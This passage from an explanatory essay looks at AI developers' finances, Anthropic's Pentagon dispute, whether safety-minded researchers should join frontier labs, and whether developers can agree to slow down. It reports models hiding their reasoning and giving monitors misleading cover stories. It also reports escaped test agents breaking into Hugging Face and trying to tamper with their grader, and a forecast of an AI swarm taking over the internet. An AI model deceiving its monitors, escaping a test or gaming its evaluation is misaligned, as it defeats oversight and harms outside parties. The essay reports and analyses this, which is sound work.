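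Much of this money pays for computing power, which Anthropic uses to serve customers and to train more capable models. The New York Times calculated that the contracts for computing and other infrastructure that Anthropic listed before it went public could cost up to $807 billion. The largest deal mentioned in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) is one with Amazon for $110 billion, which lasts until 2036.

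Some of the money customers pay Anthropic goes to its competitors. Its suppliers of computing power include Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. A customer who leaves Grok for Claude because xAI got an F may therefore still send a few cents of every dollar to xAI's owner. The SpaceX contract runs through 2029, though Anthropic can cancel it from 2027 with 90 days' notice.

The commitments could also make it harder for Anthropic to slow down. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* calculates that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recover what it has promised to spend. Its revenues for the first three quarters of 2026 were $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion, which is very fast growth, but the growth has already slowed. Anthropic has to pay for some of the computing power whether it uses it or not.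 These bills will make a long pause much more painful than it would have been in 2023, and Anthropic signed the contracts because of its customers' enthusiasm.

But revenue can pay for caution too. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter and had about $132 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June. It can afford to delay a model for six weeks or move a hundred people to safety work, which a company close to bankruptcy couldn't do. Anthropic's seven co-founders, not its customers, decide whether the money pays for speed or caution, because the co-founders, including Amodei, were due to keep 50.1% of the votes after the company went public.

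The effect depends largely on whether the purchase replaces another one. Someone who cancels a $20 ChatGPT subscription and buys Claude for the same price moves $20 a month from one frontier developer to another, and total spending on AI stays the same. Someone who had no subscription and buys Claude because it seems like the responsible choice adds $20 a month to the total. Only a person who cancels without buying a replacement reduces the total. Anthropic's revenue has grown far too quickly for switching alone to be a likely explanation, so much of it must be new money, which attracts investment to the whole industry.

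If the customer switches, the effect on safety depends on how much more careful the new company is and on whether one winner will decide the outcome for everybody. The effect of one subscription is far too small to measure. A larger effect is most likely to come from rivals noticing why their customers are leaving.

### The Pentagon dispute

The best evidence so far about whether they do comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In talks over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. The talks failed over these positions, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation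 of Anthropic* (2026).

On Friday 27 February, as the talks collapsed, OpenAI announced its own deal, under which it would in effect replace Anthropic in the Pentagon's classified systems, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The deal reportedly lacked the constraints that Anthropic had sought. In March the government declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which let it stop military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

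The courts have split over this. In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the designations, ruling that it broke the law it relied on and was unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic for speaking out. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind that second designation covers risks from "any person", not only from adversaries. The majority decided that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements about safety. Anthropic had challenged that ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

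The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that an army can't base its plans on software whose maker might object to a lawful mission. But it could have dealt with this by buying from another company, which it did within hours. Even Altman, whose company gained the work, called shutting Anthropic out a very bad decision.

Anthropic's refusal changed which company supplied the Pentagon but didn't leave it without a supplier, which is a discouraging sign of how much one careful seller can prevent. This is the weakest-link problem again, since a buyer who wants fewer limits needs only one developer to agree. The refusal may still have drawn attention to the issue. It also kept Anthropic out of uses it objected to, which matters to people who think a company is responsible for its own actions, whatever its rivals do.

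Consumers reacted immediately. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives figures from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. On Saturday 28 February, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at almost four times the previous day's rate. One-star reviews of the app rose by 775%. Claude became the most popular iPhone app in America, up from 124th a month earlier. On Monday, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time.

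But ChatGPT lost very few of its users. Its daily American users fell by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, yet they were only 2% below the previous week's level. Some of the weekend drop may have been the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the Monday. The dramatic percentages were possible because ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If one ChatGPT user in a hundred had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60% while ChatGPT's shrank by only 1%.

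OpenAI still responded. Within days, Altman wrote that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement. He said it would amend the contract to bar the Pentagon from using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. This is close to one of the two assurances Anthropic had sought and failed to get.

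So public pressure may have achieved something that Anthropic's negotiators couldn't, even though few people left. Altman had other reasons to act, including the comparison with Anthropic, and a promise to amend a contract is weaker than an enforced rule. But the timing and subject of the concession fit the complaints. If OpenAI was responding to its customers, it was probably more worried about its reputation and the protest growing than about the subscriptions it had already lost.

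Anthropic gained from its refusal too. The $200 million contract was worth about 4% of what the company earned in the first quarter alone, and Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose 28% on the Friday and 25% on the Saturday. The supply-chain designation threatened its business much more than losing the contract did. A developer considering a similar refusal now knows that it may be rewarded by consumers but punished by the government.

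### Individuals, businesses and governments

An individual customer has almost no bargaining power, because no AI company will negotiate over a $20 subscription. Individuals have an effect mainly when many of them react to the same event at once, as they did that weekend, because journalists and executives can then see what they are angry about. Switching is also easy, since the leading chatbots do much the same things.

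A large business has much more leverage than a subscriber. Five unnamed customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. They averaged around $1.7 billion each, as much as nine million people would pay at $20 a month. Muppidi and Hirsch note that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could leave or spend less at any time. A buyer of that size can ask for things that no subscriber could get, such as prompt reports of safety incidents or the results of tests in its own systems. It also has a selfish reason to ask, because an agent that cheats on its work could cost it a lot of money.

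Large businesses that work for the government have less freedom to choose a model. A military contractor might judge Claude the safest model available and still have to remove it from its Pentagon work if a contracting officer tells it to in writing, and few companies would give up a defence contract to keep the model they prefer.

Governments are the most powerful buyers because their conditions can affect companies that never deal with them directly. The Pentagon used that power against a seller that wanted limits on its product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the September ruling may let agencies do the same to other American companies whose restrictions interfere with government operations, even if those companies have no hostile intent. A developer deciding whether to insist on a safety condition will presumably consider this risk.

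A government could instead use its purchasing power to make AI safer. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard for safeguards against misuse and suggests that governments could require any model they buy to meet it. The standard consists entirely of defences that some developers already use, so a supplier couldn't easily claim that it was impossible to meet. Unlike a preference for Anthropic, this requirement would give every developer a way to win the contract by becoming safer.

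### When a purchase does more than a quiet switch

A company that loses a customer usually doesn't know why. The customer may have found a cheaper or faster model, or stopped needing AI. If the customer left because of a weak safety policy but didn't say so, the company is likely to cut its price or speed up its next release, which is the opposite of what the customer wanted.

Suppose a safety measure would cost a developer $200 million a year. A business that spends $100 million a year on the developer's models, half of it profit for the developer, leaves without giving a reason. Even if the developer guesses the reason, it won't spend $200 million to recover $50 million in profit. Now suppose ten such businesses announce together that they will leave in six months unless the developer adopts the measure. That puts $500 million of yearly profit at risk, so the measure is worth its cost if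 the developer thinks there is more than a 40% chance that they mean it.

The numbers are invented, but they show why a public condition can work where a quiet switch doesn't. The developer has to know exactly what the buyers want, be able to provide it, and believe that doing so will keep or win their business. It helps if outsiders can check the result. A demand to "take safety seriously" fails on most of these counts, because any company can claim to have met it.

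A boycott works in a similar way and has similar limits. The protest against OpenAI had a clear cause, and the company could meet part of the demand by changing a contract. A boycott that asks a developer to stop building advanced AI gives it no reason to make smaller improvements, since none of them would bring the customers back. It still reduces the money going into the race if participants don't buy from another developer. A boycott of Anthropic alone would probably send most of the customers who left to OpenAI or Google, which have lower grades in the Safety Index. It could also leave Anthropic with customers who care less about safety than the ones it lost.

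Buyers can also set conditions for the company they already prefer. A business that uses OpenAI's models could ask OpenAI to let outside evaluators publish as freely as Anthropic lets METR publish. A business that uses Claude could ask Anthropic for a firmer commitment to pause and stronger safeguards on military use, both of which the Future of Life Institute recommends. Anthropic has little reason to listen to customers who would stay whatever it did, so a customer's request will carry more weight if they set a deadline and are prepared to leave.

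## Should someone who fears the race work for the least-bad developer?

A skilled researcher contributes far more to a developer than a $20 subscriber does. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, spent three years on pretraining research, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because it had the better reputation for safety, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”*. On 8 September, four months after joining, he resigned and left the industry.

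### Coxon's reasons and Hubinger's

Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes Coxon's resignation posts. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted nobody else to do it responsibly. Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company shouldn't take. He was optimistic that American developers could agree to slow down. He was less hopeful about avoiding a global race, and thought that doing so might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities.

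Coxon told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also thought that people sometimes feared OpenAI and China too much, which helped them justify pushing ahead. His warning is hard to dismiss as marketing because he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still had shares in OpenAI.

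Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He said that present models pose little risk, but he worried about superintelligence produced by recursive self-improvement, which was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. He didn't endorse Coxon's charge of irresponsibility, and wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best".

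Hubinger didn't explain in these posts why he was staying, but his *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* may offer a clue. He thinks aligning AI could well be as hard as the Apollo programme, but doubts that it is as hard as P versus NP, a notoriously difficult question in computer science. Someone who thinks a problem is very hard but solvable has a good reason to keep working on it.

Others at Anthropic also agreed with much of what Coxon said. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there. Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that even Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

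The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* treats the exchange as two responses to the same trap. Coxon could no longer work under the reasoning that a worse company would take over, while Hubinger could. But their jobs also differed. Coxon worked on pretraining research, which makes models more capable, while Hubinger's team looks for ways Anthropic's attempts to make them safe could fail. Coxon may therefore have been right to leave and Hubinger right to stay.

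### The case for joining

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years studying AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design Claude's character and the principles it should follow. He explained his decision in Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*. He thinks AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in this. He also thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them try.

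Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thought it might be the best way he could help. A frontier developer can do some things that outsiders can't, such as study dangerous behaviour in the newest models and warn the public with unusual authority. He thinks Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do them. He feels worse about the future when he imagines the AI industry without Anthropic, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He is also wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business.

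80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a career advice nonprofit, adds practical reasons to join a developer. Safety researchers inside a company have access to stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues. Security staff can protect model weights from theft, which outsiders can't do. An employee may also object to a bad decision, although 80,000 Hours thinks this shouldn't be a major reason to take a job.

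Carlsmith thinks someone can do good inside a harmful organisation, for example by finding a flaw its managers would have missed, so the question doesn't depend entirely on whether Anthropic makes the world safer. But he accepts, as a first guess, that a new employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so anyone who expects to be an exception needs a specific reason.

A job that sounds like safety work may not address the greatest danger. Carlsmith considers this objection to his own role. Writing "don't take over the world" into an AI's principles is fairly easy, and the hard part may be getting the AI to obey them. He gives the objection some weight, but he thought the job was worth trying because his background suited it and he would learn how a frontier developer works.

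### Would someone else do the same job?

*Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if a given person didn't. People often use it to defend a job they have doubts about, arguing that the company would otherwise hire the next applicant.

Suppose two developers each want to hire one person to make their models more capable. Ana would bring dangerous AI ten days closer for each year she worked, and any other qualified applicant would bring it eight days closer. If there are plenty of applicants, both developers will hire someone whether or not Ana applies. But if Ben is the only other qualified applicant, one job will stay empty unless Ana takes it.

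| Other qualified applicants | Total speed-up without Ana | Total speed-up with Ana | Ana adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 16 days | 18 days | 2 days |
| Only Ben | 8 days | 18 days | 10 days |

In the second row, Ana still adds all ten days even though Ben would gladly have done her job, because he goes to the other developer instead. 80,000 Hours thinks talent is scarce, since the companies hire quickly and pay so much. One reader of Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. A job offer is also evidence that the company expects you to do better work than the runner-up, and doing harmful work better makes things worse.

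In a safety job, being better than the runner-up is an advantage. Suppose Ana would reduce her employer's risk of causing a disaster from 5% to 4.9%, while the next applicant would reduce it only to 4.98%. By taking the job, she lowers the risk by 0.08 percentage points, and she would lower it by more if the next applicant were less careful.

That argument is much weaker for a capability job. Ana may be more worried about AI than Ben, but her worry helps only if it changes what she does, for example if she reports a fault that Ben would ignore. If she trains the same model on the same schedule as he would, her being replaceable shows at best that her work does little harm, which is not a reason to do it.

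Ana also has to consider what else she could do. If she could reduce the risk by 0.1 points at a university or a government institute, she would achieve less by joining the company. Carlsmith's main doubt about his own decision was that he might do more valuable work elsewhere.

### Speed, credibility and judgement

Safety work can speed up the race too. Training AI on people's preferences, for example, made models easier to control but also much easier to sell. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall, but notes that experts disagree about which research does.

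Even a small side effect can matter. In the earlier example, five developers each have an independent 5% risk of causing a disaster. If Ana lowers her employer's risk by 0.1 percentage points, but her work speeds up the whole field enough to raise every developer's risk by 0.02 points, the benefit disappears. She would do far more good if the other developers copied her methods.

Most jobs at a frontier developer don't have even this possible benefit. Salespeople, designers and product engineers mainly help the company succeed, which helps it build more powerful AI sooner. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends, as a rule of thumb, avoiding work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards AI that transforms society. It allows exceptions, such as helping an unusually responsible company stay ahead of reckless ones. Almost anyone at Anthropic could claim that exception, so the claim needs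 the same evidence as Amodei's claim that Anthropic makes its rivals more careful.

An employee also lends the company their reputation. When a well-known critic of AI development joins Anthropic, outsiders may conclude that the company is safe enough. Carlsmith tried to prevent this by publishing his disagreements with the company, which few new employees do. For example, he worries more about misaligned AI than most of the staff and leaders seem to, and he might have pushed harder for regulation.

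Some critics think Anthropic's leaders don't deserve the credibility that staff lend them. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses them of misleading people, moving steadily closer to OpenAI's positions and lobbying to weaken useful regulation. Anthropic's abandoned pause pledge fits part of that description, but its support for other safety laws doesn't. A prospective employee who finds the accusation even half convincing should count the credibility they would lend Anthropic as a reason against joining, especially if people worried about AI would recognise their name.

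The effect on an employee's own judgement is harder to notice. 80,000 Hours warns that people may come to take the risks less seriously because their colleagues do, and that high pay can keep them in a job after they think they should leave. Before May 2024, OpenAI also used financial pressure to make departing staff promise not to criticise it, and stopped only after a public outcry.

One of Carlsmith's readers asked how he could accept shares in Anthropic when his job might include judging whether Claude was safe to release, since a warning could cost him a fortune. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real but he would accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own freedom and his family. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion said that shares hardly affected their decisions, and another reader answered that people don't notice everything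 that influences them.

Employees who plan to donate the money still face the conflict. According to that discussion, Anthropic matches relatively early employees' donations of shares to charity three to one, on up to half of their holding. An employee who wants to fund a lot of good work therefore has an unselfish reason to want the share price to rise. Other participants thought friends and colleagues distort people's views more than shares do, and refusing the shares wouldn't solve that.

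Carlsmith took some precautions. He and Anthropic agreed that he needed its approval only to write about his work there, and could write freely about everything else as long as he spoke for himself. He planned to keep his spending low enough that he could afford to leave. He had also published his views for years, so others could compare them with what he says later. A young researcher whose first serious job is at Anthropic has no such record, and may find it harder to tell whether their views have changed because of the evidence or because they work there.

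### George the chemist

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice. George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague offers to get him work in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will continue without him, and that the job will go to a chemist with no scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

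If only consequences matter, George should obviously take the job, because his family would have an income and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams thought this reasoning was much too quick. He argued that each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions, different from our responsibility for other people's. Under a theory that requires George to drop his deepest commitments whenever somebody else is about to do something worse, he is a mere channel for other people's plans.

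Williams accepted that preventing harm can sometimes matter more than refusing to take part in it. In his companion case, a traveller named Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim probably should, although he denied that the answer was obvious. Jim can save nineteen specific people, and the villagers are begging him to accept. Someone who joins a frontier developer can't be nearly as sure of saving anyone, and the people who would bear the risk haven't asked them to join.

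Coxon's old job resembled George's, because pretraining research directly advances what he feared. Hubinger is more like a chemist who goes to the weapons laboratory to stop leaks. That job is much easier to defend, but the chemist still bears some responsibility for the weapons, because a laboratory with fewer leaks can do more research.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz generalizes this point in his book *Complicity* (2000), using the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that each airman could say the city would have burned without him. Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a joint project are accountable for the harm it does, even if their own contribution made no difference. Otherwise a thousand people could destroy a city together and none of them would be accountable. "Someone else would do it" is the employee's version of a developer's argument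 from marginal risk, and it has the same weakness, since it may be true of every employee even though they build the system together.

A person can share responsibility for a harmful project and still be justified in joining it, if joining is the best way to reduce the harm. But they can't treat that justification as permanent. The political theorist Hannah Arendt wrote about officials who had kept their posts under the Nazis to stop worse people from taking them. She warned that those who choose a lesser evil quickly forget that they chose an evil. The officials' situation was far more extreme than an AI researcher's, but people can make the same mistake in any job where a worse replacement is always available.

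A safety job at the least-bad developer can be a reasonable choice for someone who expects to reduce the risk more there than anywhere else, and who could still speak out or leave. It would help them to write down before starting what would make them leave, because the decision will be harder once they have colleagues they like and shares they could lose. The case for a capability job is much weaker. The best argument for taking one is that the company deserves to win, but Hubinger, who knows Anthropic far better than most applicants do, says the company has no plan yet for the most dangerous part.

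### Staff who doubt their strongest models

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They told her that by November 2026 many employees no longer believed their employers could safely release the strongest models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or produced a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

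The insiders disagree about what to do. Some think researchers can fix the problem, and others want the companies to stop training new models. A third proposal is to keep the strongest models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that a model can be dangerous even if the company never releases it, and that Anthropic was prepared to delay or withhold models at its own expense. An unreleased OpenAI model took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, so the spokesperson was right about internal use. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

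Mills's sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a few dozen or a majority. But her report still matters to someone deciding whether to join. If companies never release their most dangerous models, only insiders and the few evaluators the companies admit can study them, which makes safety jobs there more valuable. The report also suggests that safety staff have less influence than they hoped. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that the executives would put profits first.

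The staff who talked to her may have achieved more than they could have with another internal memo. Within a day, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from them directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the next year to act (IBTimes UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*).

### What staff could do together

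A resignation can attract a lot of attention. Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, by paddo's count. On the fourth day, Amodei promised to let embedded evaluators into Anthropic, though he may have been planning that anyway. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped building more capable models.

One resignation doesn't slow a developer much because the developer can usually hire a replacement. Suppose a developer has 500 capability researchers and could find 50 qualified recruits at short notice. It can replace up to 50 people who leave. If 200 leave together, it will be 150 short, or 30% of its research staff, even though any one of them leaving alone would have made no difference.

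They would also have to come from several companies. If 200 researchers left Anthropic alone, OpenAI and Google might hire some of them and could take the lead, just as they could if Anthropic paused unilaterally.

In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a way around this. Researchers would sign a pledge to stop capability work for an agreed number of months, which would take effect only once enough people at every frontier developer had signed. Until then, a website would publish running totals but keep the names secret. Signatories could then take leave, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research. The idea came partly from biologists who agreed not to create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

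The condition would protect people from taking the risk alone, much as a player in an assurance game can be careful without losing out once the others are careful too. But nothing would force signatories to keep their word on the day. Some could lose their jobs, and those on an American work visa would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers in China might face worse. The organisers would also have to check where people worked without alerting their employers.

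The hardest requirement to meet is recruiting at every developer, because staff at the least careful companies could block the pledge by not signing. Leaving those companies out would make the threshold easier to reach but would limit how long the stoppage could safely last. One commenter estimated that the developers they trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long stoppage would need people from xAI.

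AI staff asked for much less in their largest joint statement so far, *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026. By early August it had 1,324 signatures from employees of frontier developers (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI progress. They didn't ask any company to slow down, as Nolan notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and none of them promised to stop work. Amodei signed it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement shows that people at rival companies can agree on a text, but not that staff would defy their employers.

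Staff have protested their employers' military work, with mixed results. About 4,000 Google employees got the company to drop a Pentagon contract in 2018, but Google signed a larger one in 2026, as The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* (2026) recounts. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their companies not to loosen their limits, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Both companies still agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI for any lawful purpose in classified work, though OpenAI had promised some limits on surveillance after public protest.

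A union could keep up the pressure after a single protest ends. In May 2026, Google DeepMind staff in Britain voted to form the first union at a frontier developer (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). A commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised* notes that ordinary union contracts already cover many of the things that make AI researchers afraid to act. These contracts can stop employers from firing people without good cause, help with immigration problems and let shares keep vesting during a strike.

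Staff could start with demands that their employers can meet without stopping research. For example, OpenAI employees could insist on the right to talk to outside assessors without the company's involvement, and Anthropic employees could ask for the same right with every evaluator the company admits. If employees at both companies made the demand together, neither company could object that it would fall behind the other.

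Employees may not have long to organise. In *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours tells people at frontier developers that their influence "may disappear soon", and *AI worker power is near its peak* makes the same argument in its title. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. The developers are trying to build AI that can do their researchers' work, and each step towards it makes a walkout easier to ignore.

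## Can the developers agree among themselves to slow down?

AI researchers who are afraid to stop work alone could sign a pledge that takes effect only once enough others have signed. Their employers could make a similar *conditional commitment*, a promise to take a safety measure if the other developers take it too. Anthropic made a loose one in June 2026, when it said it would slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did. In September, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind agreed with Anthropic's head that AI progress should be slower. By early December, six companies had signed a statement of good practice, and Anthropic and OpenAI had published competing ideas for a limit but hadn't agreed on one.

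### When a promise is enough

Suppose the two developers in the earlier payoff tables each promise to be careful if the other is. With a 20% risk of disaster, they are in an assurance game, and the promises work. If B is careful, A would lose 10 points by going fast, so B can rely on A's promise without trusting A's character. They only need a way to start together, such as an agreed date, because "we'll stop if they stop" can leave both waiting.

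With a 5% risk they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather have the agreement than the race, but the same promise is worthless because each gains 5 points by going fast if the other keeps its word.

An agreement holds in that case only if the expected penalty for cheating is more than 5 points. A penalty of 10 points is enough if the chance of catching a cheat is above 50%, and a penalty of 20 points is enough if the chance is above 25%. The penalty could be that the other developer starts racing again, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but this works only if that developer notices the cheating quickly.

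Executives' calls for a joint slowdown don't show which game they think they are playing, since a player in either game wants its rival to slow down. Their attitude to penalties shows more, because a company that intends to keep a promise has little to lose from a penalty for breaking it.

An agreement needs a limit everyone can measure, a way to check that members keep to it and, unless they are all in an assurance game, a penalty for breaking it. It also needs enough members. Steve's pact on the lake had a clear limit, since a filter is either on or off, but Mike didn't sign and nobody could make him.

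An agreement to slow down AI development can reduce risk even if one developer refuses to join. Suppose five developers each have an independent 5% risk, and slowing down cuts a developer's risk to 2%. The total risk falls from 22.6% to 9.6% if all five join, and to 12.4% if four do. Even if the fifth takes advantage of the others' slowdown and its own risk doubles to 10%, the total is 17.0%, still well below the 22.6% without an agreement.

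The holdout matters more if the first company to build a sufficiently powerful AI settles the outcome for everyone. In that case, if five evenly matched developers each carry a 5% risk, the total risk is 5%. If the four members of an agreement each carry a 2% risk and the holdout carries a 10% risk, the agreement increases the total risk once the holdout's chance of being first passes 37.5%.

An agreement that takes effect only if everyone joins also gives each developer a veto. If each of the five is 90% likely to join, independently of the others, the chance that they all do is 59%, but the chance that at least four do is 92%. Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's June offer as a pledge the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. An offer that took effect once four developers joined would be much harder to dismiss.

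### Amodei's three steps

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test in July, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them.

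Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that OpenAI deliberately switched off safeguards for the test, and that Amodei doesn't explain how he arrived at his forecast. That is a fair criticism of his timeline, but the agents did break into a real company that had nothing to do with their task, so the incident is still evidence that a developer can lose control of its systems.

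Amodei also explains why he wants a slowdown now when he didn't in 2023. The models of that time couldn't deceive anyone competently or act on their own, so he thinks studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes a slowdown that gave researchers even an extra year or two for that work could greatly reduce the risk.

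His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance unchecked.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, ranging from a ban on using AI for biological weapons to a full pause.

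The evaluators would provide the check that an agreement needs, and the second step would provide the limit. In Holland & Knight's example of a limit, a model that could exploit software flaws by itself at a certain rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer went any further. Developers could also limit what goes into a model, such as computing power or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei thinks developers can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, found that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

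The plan is weakest on penalties. Amodei compares his evaluators to bank supervisors, but as Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, bank supervisors have an effect because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. METR can only publish what it finds. In a prisoner's dilemma, bad publicity deters cheating only if it hurts a developer more than cheating helps it. Amodei seems to accept much of this. He wrote in the same essay that regulation would be the most effective way to slow the companies down, because it would also bind the unwilling ones.

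### What the other leaders endorsed

Reports that Amodei's rivals backed his plan overstated their agreement. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects their replies. Sam Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. The next day he said OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start work. He also wrote that AI would keep advancing rapidly, though more slowly than it otherwise could, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

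Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", but this didn't commit SpaceXAI to anything. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman endorsed the full plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed that the pace should be slower. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes Musk, Altman and Hassabis as endorsing "variations" of the proposal. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors but insisted that a handful of companies must not control AI.

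OpenAI was the only rival to promise something specific, and it promised the step that doesn't require anyone to slow down. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have let in some evaluators, and Anthropic has on its own delayed its next model. On 30 November, hours after Amodei announced that delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The joint limit, the second step of Amodei's plan, is still only proposals. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei calls Anthropic's own measures experiments, not permanent commitments, and now says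 that only a law can ensure that everyone complies.

### Why a joint slowdown could be illegal

American competition law makes the second step risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The thousand fish farmers could agree to install filters, which would give customers cleaner fish, or to catch fewer fish, which would raise the price and might increase the farmers' profits. A joint slowdown in AI has the same aim as the filter agreement but looks a lot like the agreement to catch fewer fish, because competitors would be promising to hold back better products that their customers want.

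Holland & Knight explains that a court could treat an agreement to slow down in two ways. Some agreements, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output, are illegal *per se*, so the court doesn't ask whether they did any good. Others fall under the *rule of reason*, and the court weighs their benefits to competition against the harm. Which standard the court applied would probably decide the case. An agreement to fund safety research together, with each company still setting its own schedule, would be much safer legally than an agreement to "collectively slow capability development". A law that covers some joint research gives only partial protection.

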